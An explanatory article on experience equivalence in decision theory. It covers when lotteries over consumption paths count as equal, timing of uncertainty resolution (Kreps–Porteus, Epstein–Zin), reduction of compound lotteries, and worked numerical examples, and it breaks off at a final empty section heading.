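# Experience equivalence: when lotteries over paths count as the same for the agent who lives through them

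## What is a lottery over paths, and what does the agent live through?

Experience equivalence is a condition on preferences under risk. It requires two gambles to be equally good for an agent whenever they give the same probabilities to the same experienced histories. An experienced history is the course of events as the agent goes through it. Other differences between the gambles, such as the order of the chance events or what would have happened if chance had gone differently, then give no reason to prefer one. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have worked with versions of the condition, mostly under other names, and they disagree about whether a reasonable agent has to satisfy it.

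Suppose an agent receives 50 dollars for certain at date 1, and then either 100 dollars or nothing at date 2, depending on the toss of a fair coin. The agent spends each payment on the day it arrives and can neither save nor borrow. In one arrangement, somebody tosses the coin before date 1 and tells the agent the result right away. In the other, the toss comes after date 1. Are the two arrangements the same gamble?

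### Lotteries, paths and expected utility

In decision theory, a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. EconPort's *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory*, a page for economics students, explains that the outcomes can be sums of money, goods or events. An outcome can also be a path, which is a sequence with one outcome for each date. The coin case has two paths, (50, 100) and (50, 0), and each has probability one half whether the toss comes early or late. The two arrangements are therefore the same lottery over paths.

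The idea of evaluating whole paths is old. According to *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), preferences in the original theory applied to entire plays of a game. In many games the final position settles who has won, so we can ignore the rest of the play. In other settings the earlier steps often matter too. For example, two patients who are both well by December may have had very different years.

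In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published what is now the standard account of how to rank lotteries. It rests on four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry states roughly as follows.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks at least one as no worse than the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
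- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a chance p of B, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance p of A, with C otherwise.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if some function u gives each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. For a lottery L that yields the outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected utility is

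EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The preferences determine u except for its zero point and unit. The outcomes can be paths. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a paper on using numerical rewards to specify an artificial agent's goals, states the theorem directly for probability distributions over histories.

Continuity lets us measure u. If we set u(50, 0) = 0 and u(50, 100) = 1, and the agent finds the path (50, 40) for certain exactly as good as a lottery with a 60 percent chance of (50, 100) and a 40 percent chance of (50, 0), then u(50, 40) = 0.6. The coin has an expected utility of 0.5, so this agent prefers (50, 40) for certain. By independence, it must also prefer a one-in-ten chance of (50, 40) to a one-in-ten chance of the coin, provided the two options are otherwise the same. Independence is contested, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes well-known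 choices that violate it without seeming irrational.

The formula contains probabilities and utilities, but no dates at which anyone learns anything. The theorem takes lotteries as given and does not specify how they unfold. The original theory placed all its prizes at a single standard moment to avoid comparing events in different periods. A lottery can have further lotteries as its prizes, but the theory assumes that one can always reduce it to a one-stage lottery over the basic prizes by multiplying the probabilities through. Writers often explain this step with a story in which time passes between the stages. Chew and Epstein (1989) point out in *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes towards the Timing of the Resolution* that the time in such stories is conceptual rather than real, and that the axioms themselves are atemporal.

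If the objects of preference are lotteries over paths, the early and the late toss must be equally good, because they are the same lottery. Chew and Epstein observe that much of economics adopts indifference to timing in this way, often without saying so.

### Trees, temporal lotteries and plans

Leaving the question open requires an object that records when the coin lands, such as a tree diagram. In the early arrangement, the tree forks immediately and the 50 dollars appear on both branches. In the late arrangement, the tree starts as a single line that passes through the 50 dollars and then forks.

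Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for agents who distinguish lotteries by the time at which the uncertainty resolves. The objects such agents compare are temporal lotteries, and the construction runs backwards. At the last date a temporal lottery is simply an outcome. At any earlier date it is a pair: an outcome now, and a probability distribution over the temporal lotteries that may start at the next date. With a date 0 at which nothing happens, the coin case becomes

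early toss: (0, ½(50, 100) ⊕ ½(50, 0))

late toss: (0, (50, ½100 ⊕ ½0)),

where ⊕ joins the branches of a chance event. The first formula has two possible futures at date 1, each of them certain. The second has one future at date 1, and that one is still risky. An example in Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, has the same shape: a payoff of 1, then 5, then 10 or 0, with the last uncertainty resolved early or late.

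Many different temporal lotteries give the same lottery over paths. Suppose that before date 1 the agent hears a forecast of the coin toss that is right three times in four. Half the time the forecast is good and the chance of 100 dollars rises to ¾; half the time it is bad and the chance falls to ¼. Multiplying along the branches and adding gives ½ · ¾ + ½ · ¼ = ½, so the paths have the same probabilities as before. Varying the forecast's accuracy produces any number of different trees, all with the same possible payments and the same probabilities.

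So far the agent has made no choices. A decision tree contains choice points as well as chance events, and a plan (or policy) is a rule that fixes what the agent does at every choice point it might reach. In *Plans of Action*, Piermont and Teper (2019) describe contingent plans, in which the action at any stage depends on the outcomes of earlier actions. More generally, the action may depend on anything the agent has observed. Suppose a generous trader offers, at date 1, to exchange whatever the agent would receive at date 2 for a certain 40 dollars at date 2. If the toss is early, the agent can accept after tails and refuse after heads, so there are four plans, with two choices at each of two points. If the toss is late, there are only two plans: accept or refuse.

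With the utilities above, the best plan after an early toss gives (50, 100) or (50, 40) with equal chances, so its expected utility is ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.6 = 0.8. The best plan before a late toss is to accept, which has expected utility 0.6. Early news is therefore valuable here. This is consistent with experience equivalence because the two plans lead to different probabilities over paths. The original case rules out saving and borrowing because saving would have a similar effect, since an agent that already knew date 2 would bring nothing could put aside part of the 50 dollars. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) similarly distinguish a "pure psychic preference" for early or late resolution of risky consumption from the planning value that early news about income can have. The dispute over timing concerns the psychic preference, which remains when the agent cannot act on the news.

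### What the agent goes through

An agent follows only one branch of the tree, and some things along that branch may stay hidden from it. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a work on how artificial agents should plan under uncertainty, distinguishes the complete history of a system, which includes all its states, observations and actions, from the observable history, which includes only the observations and actions. An agent must base its plan on the observable history because it has access to nothing else.

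In a third version of the coin case, somebody tosses the coin before date 1 but seals the result in an envelope until date 2. The agent can't distinguish this physically early toss from a late one, because in both cases it receives 50 dollars without knowing the result and learns the result afterwards. If only the experienced history counts, the sealed toss and the late toss must be equally good.

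The announced early toss is a harder case. It produces the same payments as the late toss, with the same probabilities, but the agent knows the result during date 1 only if the toss is early. If experience consists of the payments alone, the experienced histories match and the condition requires indifference. If experience also includes what the agent observes and when, the histories differ and the condition doesn't rank the two arrangements. The meaning of "same experience" therefore depends on what the history includes, and much of the disagreement about the condition is over what to include.

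The condition is appealing in the version that counts only payments. Whenever the coin is tossed, the agent gets 50 dollars and then 100 if it lands heads, or 50 dollars and then nothing if it lands tails. The chance of heads is also the same. Since the timing of the toss changes nothing the agent receives, it seems a poor reason to prefer one arrangement to the other.

Chew and Epstein give an example that challenges this. A doctoral student is about to leave for a prepaid month's holiday in France. The examiners have graded the final exams but not published the results. The student can learn the grade before leaving or after coming home. The trip will go ahead either way, so learning the grade early cannot improve any plan. Some people would want to know before leaving, some would rather wait, and some would not care. Chew and Epstein regard either preference as perfectly rational.

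A defender of experience equivalence can reply that the student lives through the month of worry, so the two options differ in experience and the example is not a counterexample. This seems right, but the defender then needs a limit on what counts as part of the experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar defence of expected utility theory, which handles awkward choices by redescribing the outcomes, for instance to include regret. According to the entry, the theory becomes vacuous without a principled limit on redescription. Likewise, if the experienced history can include whatever an agent turns out to care about, experience equivalence excludes no preference. With a limit, some preferences that look reasonable will violate the condition. Redescribing experience also does not help with people who care about things no experience contains, such as a danger they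 ran without knowing it.

### Names for the condition

"Experience equivalence" is not a standard term. The literature has several established names, from different settings, for the condition or close relatives of it.

- Reduction of compound lotteries is the name in the general theory of risk. It equates a lottery that has lotteries as prizes with the one-stage lottery that has the same final probabilities.
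- Timing indifference is the name Chew and Epstein use for indifference between early and late resolution of the same uncertain consumption. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) has "indifference to temporal resolution of uncertainty" and counts it among the desirable properties of a model of choice over time.
- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions comes from the theory of sequential decisions. It is an axiom of Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, and requires indifference between two policies that generate identical stochastic processes from the same starting state.

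These names refer to different conditions. Reduction, in its atemporal form, does not involve dates. Timing indifference requires the announced toss to be exactly as good as the late one. The axiom in Pitis does not require this if the state of the world includes the result of the toss, because the two arrangements then generate different processes, only one of which shows heads or tails before date 1. It does equate plans that differ only at points the agent never reaches. For example, two agents may both refuse the trader's 40 dollars, though one would have spent the money on wine and the other on books. Their plans are equally good under the axiom because neither agent ever has the money to spend.

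## When do two lotteries give the same experience?

Timing indifference and the irrelevance of unrealizable actions differ in what they ignore. To state experience equivalence exactly, we need to specify which parts of what happens belong to the agent's experience, and we can do this with a function. A run is a complete route through a tree, from the start to the last date. It includes every chance event, observation, action and outcome on the route, each with its date. An experience map e assigns to each run r a history e(r), the part of the run that the agent lives through.

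Once the agent has a plan, the tree gives each run a probability, so a tree with a plan amounts to a lottery p over runs. The probability of a history h is the total probability of the runs that produce it:

pₑ(h) = the sum of p(r) over all runs r with e(r) = h.

Experience equivalence for the map e is the axiom that the agent is indifferent between p and q if pₑ(h) = qₑ(h) for every history h.

### What the history includes

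The axiom has no definite content until we choose e, as the three versions of the coin case show.

| The history includes | Sealed toss and late toss | Announced toss and late toss |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | Same | Same |
| Outcomes and observations, with dates | Same | Different |
| Every event, including hidden ones | Different | Different |

Actions can matter too. An agent may end up with the path (50, 40) because it accepted the trader's offer or because somebody gave it the 40 dollars. These runs have the same history under a map that includes only outcomes, but not under one that includes actions.

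Beliefs and feelings are more complicated because they can depend on what might have happened. Suppose two people each win 100 dollars in a draw, one with a 99 percent chance of winning and the other with a 1 percent chance. They hear the same announcement and receive the same sum, but the person with the 1 percent chance is probably more surprised. The difference comes from the probabilities of branches that neither winner entered. A map that includes beliefs therefore needs both the run and the whole tree as inputs.

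The less a map includes, the stronger the axiom becomes. Suppose a map f discards everything that e discards and possibly more, so that we can calculate f(r) from e(r) alone. If two lotteries give the same probability to each history under e, they also do so under f, because each probability under f is a sum of probabilities under e. An agent who satisfies the axiom for f must then be indifferent between them, and so also satisfies the axiom for e. The axiom requires indifference only between lotteries with identical probabilities for complete runs if the map includes everything, and between all lotteries if the map sends every run to the same history.

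### Four conditions on outcomes

Even if only outcomes count, there are several ways to compare them. The following conditions run from weakest to strongest.

- Same-tree condition: the agent is indifferent between gambles that have the same tree and so form the same temporal lottery.
- Path equivalence: the agent is indifferent between lotteries that give the same probabilities to complete paths.
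- Date-by-date equivalence: the agent is indifferent between lotteries that give the same probabilities to the outcomes at each single date.
- Final-outcome equivalence: the agent is indifferent between lotteries that give the same probabilities to the last outcome.

The same-tree condition excludes very little. It rules out a preference for dice over coins when both give the same odds at the same time, but allows any attitude to timing. The agents in Kreps and Porteus satisfy it, yet in general no single utility function on the vector of payoffs can represent their choices.

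The order of the conditions follows from three proofs. First, if two trees are the same, so are their path probabilities, because we get the probability of a path by multiplying the probabilities along each run that produces it and adding the results. Second, if the path probabilities are the same, so are the probabilities at each date, because the chance of an outcome x at date t is the total probability of the paths with x in position t. Third, if the probabilities agree at every date, they agree at the last one. So any agent who satisfies final-outcome equivalence also satisfies date-by-date equivalence and, by the same argument, path equivalence and the same-tree condition.

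None of these steps works in reverse, as three pairs of lotteries show.

| Pair | What is the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| (50, 100) or (50, 0), with an early or a late toss | Path probabilities | The tree |
| (100, 100) or (0, 0), against (100, 0) or (0, 100), all at even odds | Probabilities at each date | Path probabilities |
| (100, 50) for certain, against (0, 50) for certain | The last outcome | The outcome at date 1 |

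The pairs also show that the conditions are distinct, because for each pair some agents satisfy the weaker condition but have a preference that the stronger one forbids. A student who wants the exam result before the holiday, as in Chew and Epstein's example, can satisfy the same-tree condition but violates path equivalence. An agent who ranks lotteries by the expected square root of the total payment satisfies path equivalence. This agent values (100, 100) or (0, 0) at ½√200, or about 7.1, and (100, 0) or (0, 100) at √100 = 10, so it violates date-by-date equivalence. An agent who maximizes the expected total satisfies date-by-date equivalence, because the expected total is the sum of the expected payments at each date. But this agent prefers (100, 50) to (0, 50), which violates final-outcome equivalence.

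Almost anyone who spends the money as it arrives would share that last preference. Final-outcome equivalence is better suited to games where only the final position matters.

"Final outcome" here means the last outcome, not the sum of all outcomes. The paths (100, 0) and (0, 100) have the same total but different last outcomes. Equal probabilities for each total can't be placed in the order above. They follow from equal path probabilities but not from equal probabilities at each date, because one lottery in the middle pair totals either 200 or nothing, while the other always totals 100. The description of the outcomes also matters. If the numbers recorded accumulated savings instead of daily payments, and the agent spent nothing, (100, 50) would become (100, 150), and its last entry would be the total.

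In much of the literature on compound lotteries, path equivalence, date-by-date equivalence and final-outcome equivalence are the same. For example, *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger, 2010) studies lotteries whose only prize is a sum of money at the end. Each path then contains just one outcome, so reduction of compound lotteries can stand for any of the three. With consumption at several dates, the three can differ, so one has to say which is meant.

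### From trees to whole histories

An agent who satisfies experience equivalence can rank lotteries using only the probabilities of their histories. Suppose the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and let P and Q be two distributions over histories. Take any tree p that produces P and any tree q that produces Q, and rank P above Q if the agent prefers p to q. This ranking doesn't depend on which trees we choose. If p′ also produces P and q′ also produces Q, then experience equivalence makes p′ as good as p, and q′ as good as q. By transitivity, the agent ranks p′ and q′ in the same way as p and q. Conversely, any agent who ranks trees only by the probabilities of their histories satisfies experience equivalence.

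Textbooks often build this step into their definitions. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) defines preferences only over simple lotteries and assigns each compound lottery a corresponding simple one. An agent in this framework therefore cannot violate reduction.

Suppose now that some tree produces every distribution over histories, and that the ranking of these distributions satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The theorem on expected utility then gives a function U on histories such that the value of a lottery p is

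V(p) = the sum of pₑ(h)U(h) over all histories h.

The function U gives one number to a whole history. Nothing in the theorem requires this number to be a sum of separate utilities for the dates, although economists often assume that it is. Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva (2025), in *Stochastic impatience and the separation of time and risk preferences*, show what happens if the sum applies only in the absence of risk. They consider agents who rank certain streams of consumption by discounted utility and rank lotteries over streams by expected utility. Such an agent maximizes the expected value of

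φ(weighted average over the dates t of u(xₜ)),

where u is the utility of consumption at one date, the weights decline over time, and φ is some increasing function. The formula reduces to a sum over dates only if φ is a straight line.

The middle pair of lotteries shows what φ does. If both dates have equal weight, with u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, the averages are 1 for (100, 100), 0 for (0, 0), and ½ for both (100, 0) and (0, 100).

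| φ(z) | (100, 100) or (0, 0) | (100, 0) or (0, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| z | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| √z | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| z² | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The three agents rank all riskless paths the same way, because an increasing φ preserves the order of the averages, and disagree only under risk. All three satisfy path equivalence and independence, but only the agent with the linear φ is indifferent between the two lotteries. The agent with the square-root φ prefers the lottery in which a bad date always comes with a good one, an attitude known as correlation aversion.

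U can also differ even more from a sum. Dillenberger and colleagues mention habit formation and memorable consumption, where the value of today's consumption depends on what came before. An excellent dinner may be worth less the day after another one, and a holiday may be worth more because of the memories it leaves. Neither effect conflicts with path equivalence, since the path includes both the earlier and the later date.

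These results concern lotteries over streams whose uncertainty resolves at a fixed date, a restriction that hides violations of path equivalence. Epstein–Zin preferences, a recursive model common in finance, take the form with φ once the date of resolution is fixed. Over trees with different dates of resolution, they can favour early or late resolution. A researcher who offers only lotteries that resolve at the same time would find behaviour consistent with path equivalence whether the agent prefers early or late resolution.

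### Equivalence without independence

Expected utility over histories requires both experience equivalence and independence, but an agent can satisfy either without the other. Experience equivalence requires the agent to be indifferent between lotteries that give the same experience, while independence requires the agent's ranking of two lotteries to stay the same when each is mixed with a third in the same proportion.

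Rank-dependent utility satisfies equivalence and violates independence. Dillenberger and Lu (2026) note in *Pure Risk* that the rule extends to prizes other than money, so the prizes can be whole histories. The histories are ranked from best to worst, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting the i-th history or a better one. The rule gives the i-th history the weight w(Pᵢ) − w(Pᵢ₋₁), where P₀ = 0 and w is an increasing function with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. The value of the lottery is the weighted sum of the histories' utilities. When w(P) = P, this is expected utility. Otherwise, a history's weight can depend on its rank as well as its probability.

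A familiar pair of choices violates independence. In experiments, most people choose a certain $3,000 over an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but they choose a 20 percent chance of $4,000 over a 25 percent chance of $3,000. Each option in the second choice is a one-in-four chance of getting the corresponding option in the first, and nothing otherwise, so independence requires the same ranking both times. Dillenberger describes this as one version of the Allais paradox.

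Let each prize arrive at date 2 after a fixed 50 dollars at date 1, let the utility of a path equal its second payment, and take w(P) = P/(2 − P). The rank-dependent values are then

- 3000 for the certain 3000, and (0.8/1.2) · 4000 ≈ 2667 for the 80 percent chance of 4000;
- (0.25/1.75) · 3000 ≈ 429 for the 25 percent chance of 3000, and (0.2/1.8) · 4000 ≈ 444 for the 20 percent chance of 4000.

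The rule reproduces the majority's choices, and it satisfies path equivalence because it uses only the probabilities of paths. The choices involve no comparison between trees with the same path probabilities, so the experiments give no evidence against path equivalence.

Other rules break independence for other reasons. Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, subtract a complexity term from expected utility, which in one version depends only on the number of distinct possible prizes. Suppose this term is 0 for one prize and 0.1 for two. A coin toss between prizes with utilities 1 and 0 is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, the same as a certain prize with utility 0.4. If each option is instead mixed half and half with the prize of utility 1, the mixture with the certain prize is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and the mixture with the coin toss is worth 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65,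 so the agent is no longer indifferent.

This agent receives only one prize, and the outcome contains no record of the others it might have received. Path equivalence still permits the complexity cost, because two lotteries with the same path probabilities have the same number of possible prizes. The condition prevents the agent from distinguishing between equal distributions, but doesn't require it to value each history separately and then take an average.

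Dillenberger and Lu go further and allow two equally good histories to affect a lottery differently. In their example, someone finds a holiday in Rome as good as 3000 dollars, one in New York as good as 2950 and one in Barcelona as good as 2800. This person is risk-neutral over money, so under expected utility a coin toss between Rome and Barcelona would be worth 2900 dollars, less than New York. But the person prefers the coin toss, because they tolerate more risk about cities than about money. The model lets risk tolerance vary between groups of prizes, with expected utility holding within each group. Its inputs are ordinary probabilities over prizes, so the agent is still indifferent between lotteries with the same distribution over prizes.

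Even date-by-date equivalence allows violations of independence. In *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) examine a model in which the agent replaces the risky consumption at each date with its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that is exactly as good, and then adds up the discounted utilities of these amounts. One function, V, describes the agent's attitude to risk, and another, u, describes trade-offs over time.

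Let V(c) be the fourth root of c, let u(c) = √c, and leave out discounting. Then (100, 0) for certain is worth √100 + √0 = 10, and so is (0, 100). A fair coin toss between the two gives each date an even chance of 100 or nothing, with a certainty equivalent of (½ · 100^¼)⁴ = 6.25, so the coin toss is worth √6.25 + √6.25 = 5. Independence would require it to be worth 10, because both paths are worth 10. The lottery between (100, 100) and (0, 0) is also worth 5, as date-by-date equivalence requires.

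### Independence without equivalence

For the opposite case, we need the independence axiom for trees. We mix two trees by tossing a coin at the start to decide which one the agent enters. The axiom is otherwise the same as for lotteries.

Chew and Epstein give a recursive rule with this property. At each point the agent can reach at date 1, the rule takes the expected utility z of what may follow at date 2. It applies an increasing function Φ to z, then averages the results over the points at date 1. In the coin case, suppose the utility of the path is 1 after heads and 0 after tails, and Φ(z) = z². An early toss leads to z = 1 or z = 0, so its value is ½ · 1² + ½ · 0² = 0.5. A late toss leaves z = ½ throughout date 1, so its value is (½)² = 0.25.

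The agent prefers the early toss even though the path probabilities are identical, which violates path equivalence. Independence for trees still holds because the final averaging is linear in the probabilities at date 1. A tree that leads to tree d with probability λ and to tree d′ otherwise is worth λV(d) + (1 − λ)V(d′). If Φ is a straight line, timing has no effect.

### Two-stage lotteries without reduction

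Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, studied the same separation without consumption along the way. The first-stage prizes of a two-stage lottery are tickets for further lotteries. Under compound independence, an agent who prefers one ticket to another also prefers to have it in place of the other in any two-stage lottery. Segal noted evidence that people sometimes violate reduction of compound lotteries but seem to obey compound independence.

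Reduction and compound independence, together with continuity, imply expected utility. Reduction or compound independence alone is compatible with any continuous preferences over one-stage lotteries in which more money is better. We can extend such preferences to two-stage lotteries by multiplying the probabilities across stages, which satisfies reduction. Or we can replace each second-stage lottery with its certainty equivalent and apply the same preferences to the resulting one-stage lottery, which satisfies compound independence. We therefore cannot tell from an agent's choices between one-stage lotteries which extension the agent uses.

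The extensions differ if the agent uses the rank-dependent rule above, with w(P) = P/(2 − P). Considered alone, the even chance of 100 dollars or nothing at date 2 has the value (0.5/1.5) · 100 ≈ 33.3 if the agent learns the result in one step, whether early or late. Suppose the agent first sees the forecast that is right three times in four. A good forecast leaves a 75 percent chance of winning, worth 0.6 · 100 = 60, and a bad forecast leaves a 25 percent chance, worth about 14.3. An even chance of 60 or 14.3 has the value ⅓ · 60 + ⅔ · 14.3 ≈ 29.5, so the forecast makes the lottery worse even though the probability of winning is still one half.

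An agent can therefore be indifferent between the early and the late coin and still violate path equivalence. Dillenberger uses the term "time neutrality" for indifference to the date of a one-step resolution. Chew and Epstein's "timing indifference" is broader, because it also covers an early coin toss that only decides between two further lotteries. A test of path equivalence should therefore include trees in which news arrives in parts.

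According to Dillenberger, Yoram Halevy asked subjects to price four compound lotteries in an experiment published in 2007. About 60 percent behaved consistently with time neutrality and compound independence, and about 40 percent behaved in line with a recursive model without expected utility. The second group gave roughly equal prices to the lotteries that resolved in one step and a lower price to one that resolved gradually, which is the same pattern as in the calculation above.

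The difference can matter when an institution chooses a procedure. *Allocation Mechanisms Without Reduction* (Dillenberger and Segal, 2021) considers ways of assigning houses to people by chance. Standard models treat two procedures as the same if they give the same probabilities to the successful matchings, but agents with recursive preferences may systematically prefer one to the other. Dillenberger and Segal use this to design a procedure based on priority groups, which such agents prefer to two popular alternatives under certain conditions. An agent who satisfies path equivalence, with the assigned house as the only outcome, would gain nothing from the redesign.

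### Equivalence between programs

In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) apply a similar idea to an agent who chooses between programs rather than lotteries or trees. Programs combine basic actions with tests of the world and random devices. An example is "if the forecast is sunny, go to the beach; otherwise, go to the museum". Each program a has a function fₐ that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, for every combination of test results. The condition EQUIV requires the agent to be indifferent between programs a and b if fₐ = f_b.

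For example, suppose that in one program the agent first tosses a coin. After heads it stays at home, and after tails it checks the forecast and goes to the beach if it is sunny and to the museum if not. In another program the agent checks the forecast first, then tosses a coin to choose between home and the beach if it is sunny, or between home and the museum if not. Whatever the forecast, each action has the same probability in both programs, so EQUIV requires the agent to be indifferent between them. The function fₐ omits the order of the steps and whether the agent ever saw the forecast, much as an experience map that includes only outcomes omits the date of a coin toss.

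EQUIV equates fewer things than experience equivalence does. For example, suppose one bet pays 100 dollars if the forecast is sunny and another pays 100 dollars if it isn't. Even if both forecasts have probability one half, EQUIV does not apply to the bets, because they pay in different circumstances and so have different functions. Path equivalence does apply, because it depends only on the probabilities of the payments, regardless of which events produce them.

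Equivalence is again a separate assumption from independence. Blume and colleagues replace the usual independence axiom with cancellation, which says roughly that if two lists contain the same choices in different orders, the agent cannot prefer every item on one list to the item in the same position on the other. They prove that their full cancellation axiom for programs with random devices holds exactly when a simpler cancellation axiom and EQUIV both hold.

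The framework also allows for agents who fail to notice that two descriptions mean the same thing. Blume and colleagues discuss a 1982 experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group read that of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 survive the post-operative period, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five years. Of 100 patients who have radiation, all survive the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five years. The other group read the same statistics expressed as deaths. In the first group, 18 percent preferred radiation, compared with 44 percent in the second.

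Blume and colleagues treat "90 live" and "10 die" as different tests unless the agent's own theory of the world connects them. An agent whose theory does so must treat the two versions alike. Otherwise, the programs have different functions, and the agent can give different answers while satisfying all the axioms.

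## Should it matter when uncertainty is resolved?

An agent can prefer an early coin toss to a late one and still satisfy independence for trees, as Chew and Epstein's recursive rule shows. That rule is a special case of Kreps and Porteus's 1978 theory. Economists now use another special case, Epstein–Zin preferences, to explain the returns on shares and bonds. Agents with such preferences generally violate path equivalence, so the evidence about them is relevant to whether the timing of news should matter.

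### How Kreps and Porteus value a tree

The calculation starts at the last date, where each outcome has a utility, and moves backwards. At each earlier date it has three steps.

1. At each point the agent might reach, take the expected value z of everything that may follow.
2. Combine z with the outcome c at that point to get the value of the point, u(c, z).
3. Average the values of the points that chance could lead to. This average serves as z at the date before.

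The function u increases with z but may be curved. In the coin case, the agent receives 50 dollars at date 1 under both arrangements, so we only need u(50, z). Let the utility of the date 2 payment equal its amount in dollars, and let u(50, z) = z²/100.

This is the calculation for Chew and Epstein's rule with the numbers multiplied by 100. The early toss is worth 50 and the late toss 25, so this agent prefers the early toss.

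Now let u(50, z) = 10√z. With an early toss, z is 100 after heads and 0 after tails, so the two points are worth 100 and 0, and the average is again 50. A late toss leaves z at 50 throughout date 1 and is worth 10√50, or about 70.7, so this agent prefers the late toss. The table also includes the forecast that is right three times in four, which leaves z at 75 or 25, and an agent with u(50, z) = z.

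| Arrangement | u = z²/100 | u = 10√z | u = z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early toss | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Forecast, then late toss | 31.3 | 68.3 | 50 |
| Late toss | 25 | 70.7 | 50 |

These preferences can be strong. The agent with the square would accept an early toss for 70.7 dollars instead of a late toss for 100 dollars, since ½ · 70.7²/100 = 25. The agent with the square root would accept a late toss for 50 dollars instead of an early toss for 100 dollars.

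In this theory, a preference about timing is a difference between an agent's attitudes to risks that resolve early and risks that resolve late. Both agents find the late toss as good as a certain 50 dollars at date 2, so they are neutral towards late risks. But the agent with the square finds the early toss as good as a certain 70.7 dollars, and the agent with the square root finds it only as good as a certain 25 dollars.

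### Why only a straight line gives path equivalence

Suppose chance leads to a continuation worth z₁ with probability λ and to one worth z₂ otherwise, after the same outcome c. Path equivalence requires early and late resolution to be equally good, so

λu(c, z₁) + (1 − λ)u(c, z₂) = u(c, λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₂).

The left side is the value of learning the result before c, and the right side is the value of learning it afterwards. If the two sides are equal for all z₁, z₂ and λ, the graph of u against z is a straight line, so u(c, z) = a(c) + b(c)z for some functions a and b. If the graph bends upwards anywhere, the agent prefers early resolution of some lottery, and if it bends downwards anywhere, the agent prefers late resolution of some lottery.

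Conversely, suppose u has this form. If there are two dates and v(c₂) is the utility of the last outcome, the value of the tree is the expected value of a(c₁) + b(c₁)v(c₂), which depends only on the probabilities of the paths. The same substitution works for any number of dates, so the agent maximizes expected utility over paths. According to Kubler and colleagues, Kreps and Porteus proved that timing indifference reduces their theory to expected utility in this way.

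A straight line in z still leaves room for habits and other effects between dates, because b can depend on c.

Whether an agent wants early news could also depend on what has already happened to it. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) studies agents whose attitudes to time and risk depend on their whole history of states and consumption. Such an agent might want early news after a good year and prefer to wait after a bad one.

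### Epstein–Zin preferences

Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published their version of the theory in 1989. The utility at date t is

Uₜ = [(1 − β)cₜ^ρ + βμₜ^ρ]^(1/ρ), where μₜ = (E[Uₜ₊₁^α])^(1/α).

Here cₜ is consumption, β is the weight on the future, and μₜ is the certainty equivalent of future utility. The parameter ρ determines how readily the agent accepts less consumption at one date for more at another, which economists usually report as the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, EIS = 1/(1 − ρ). The parameter α determines the agent's attitude to risk, usually reported as relative risk aversion, RRA = 1 − α.

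Expected discounted utility is the special case α = ρ, where RRA must equal 1/EIS. An agent who dislikes risk must then also dislike consumption that varies over time, even without risk. Epstein–Zin preferences let economists choose RRA and EIS separately, which Backus, Routledge and Zin call a useful separation. The agent then prefers early resolution if RRA is greater than 1/EIS, and late resolution if it is smaller.

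Suppose consumption is 100 at date 1, and a fair coin determines whether it is 100 (heads) or 25 (tails) at date 2. Let β = ½, ρ = ½ and α = −1, so that EIS and RRA are both 2. Consumption after tails must be positive because, with negative α, any chance of zero consumption would outweigh everything else.

- If the toss is late, the certainty equivalent of 100 or 25 is 2/(1/100 + 1/25) = 40. Utility at date 1 is (½√100 + ½√40)², or about 66.6.
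- If the toss is early, utility at date 1 is 100 after heads and (½√100 + ½√25)² = 56.25 after tails. The certainty equivalent of these two is 72.

Utility rises in proportion to consumption when consumption at both dates is scaled by the same factor. The agent would therefore give up as much as 1 − 66.6/72, or about 7.5 percent, of its consumption at both dates to have the toss early. If ρ were also −1, the early and late tosses would both give a utility of about 57.1, and the agent would give up nothing to have the toss early.

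### News that helps with planning

Path equivalence allows an agent to want early news that improves its plans, as with the trader's offer, so the dispute is only about news the agent cannot use. But what looks like a pure preference for early news may still come from a planning motive. *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* (Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki, 2014) reports a suggestion from Kreps and Porteus that the agent may have more basic preferences over things the model leaves out, and that early news may help it plan for those. For instance, somebody who knows where they will spend the summer can start learning the language. If the outcomes recorded the language lessons, early and late news would lead to different paths.

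Hidden planning can explain a taste for early news but not for late news, because hearing news earlier cannot worsen the best plan of an agent who maximizes expected utility and is free to ignore the news. Epstein and colleagues find this explanation plausible in theory but want a more concrete story before they believe it could account for a large effect.

### How much would an agent pay?

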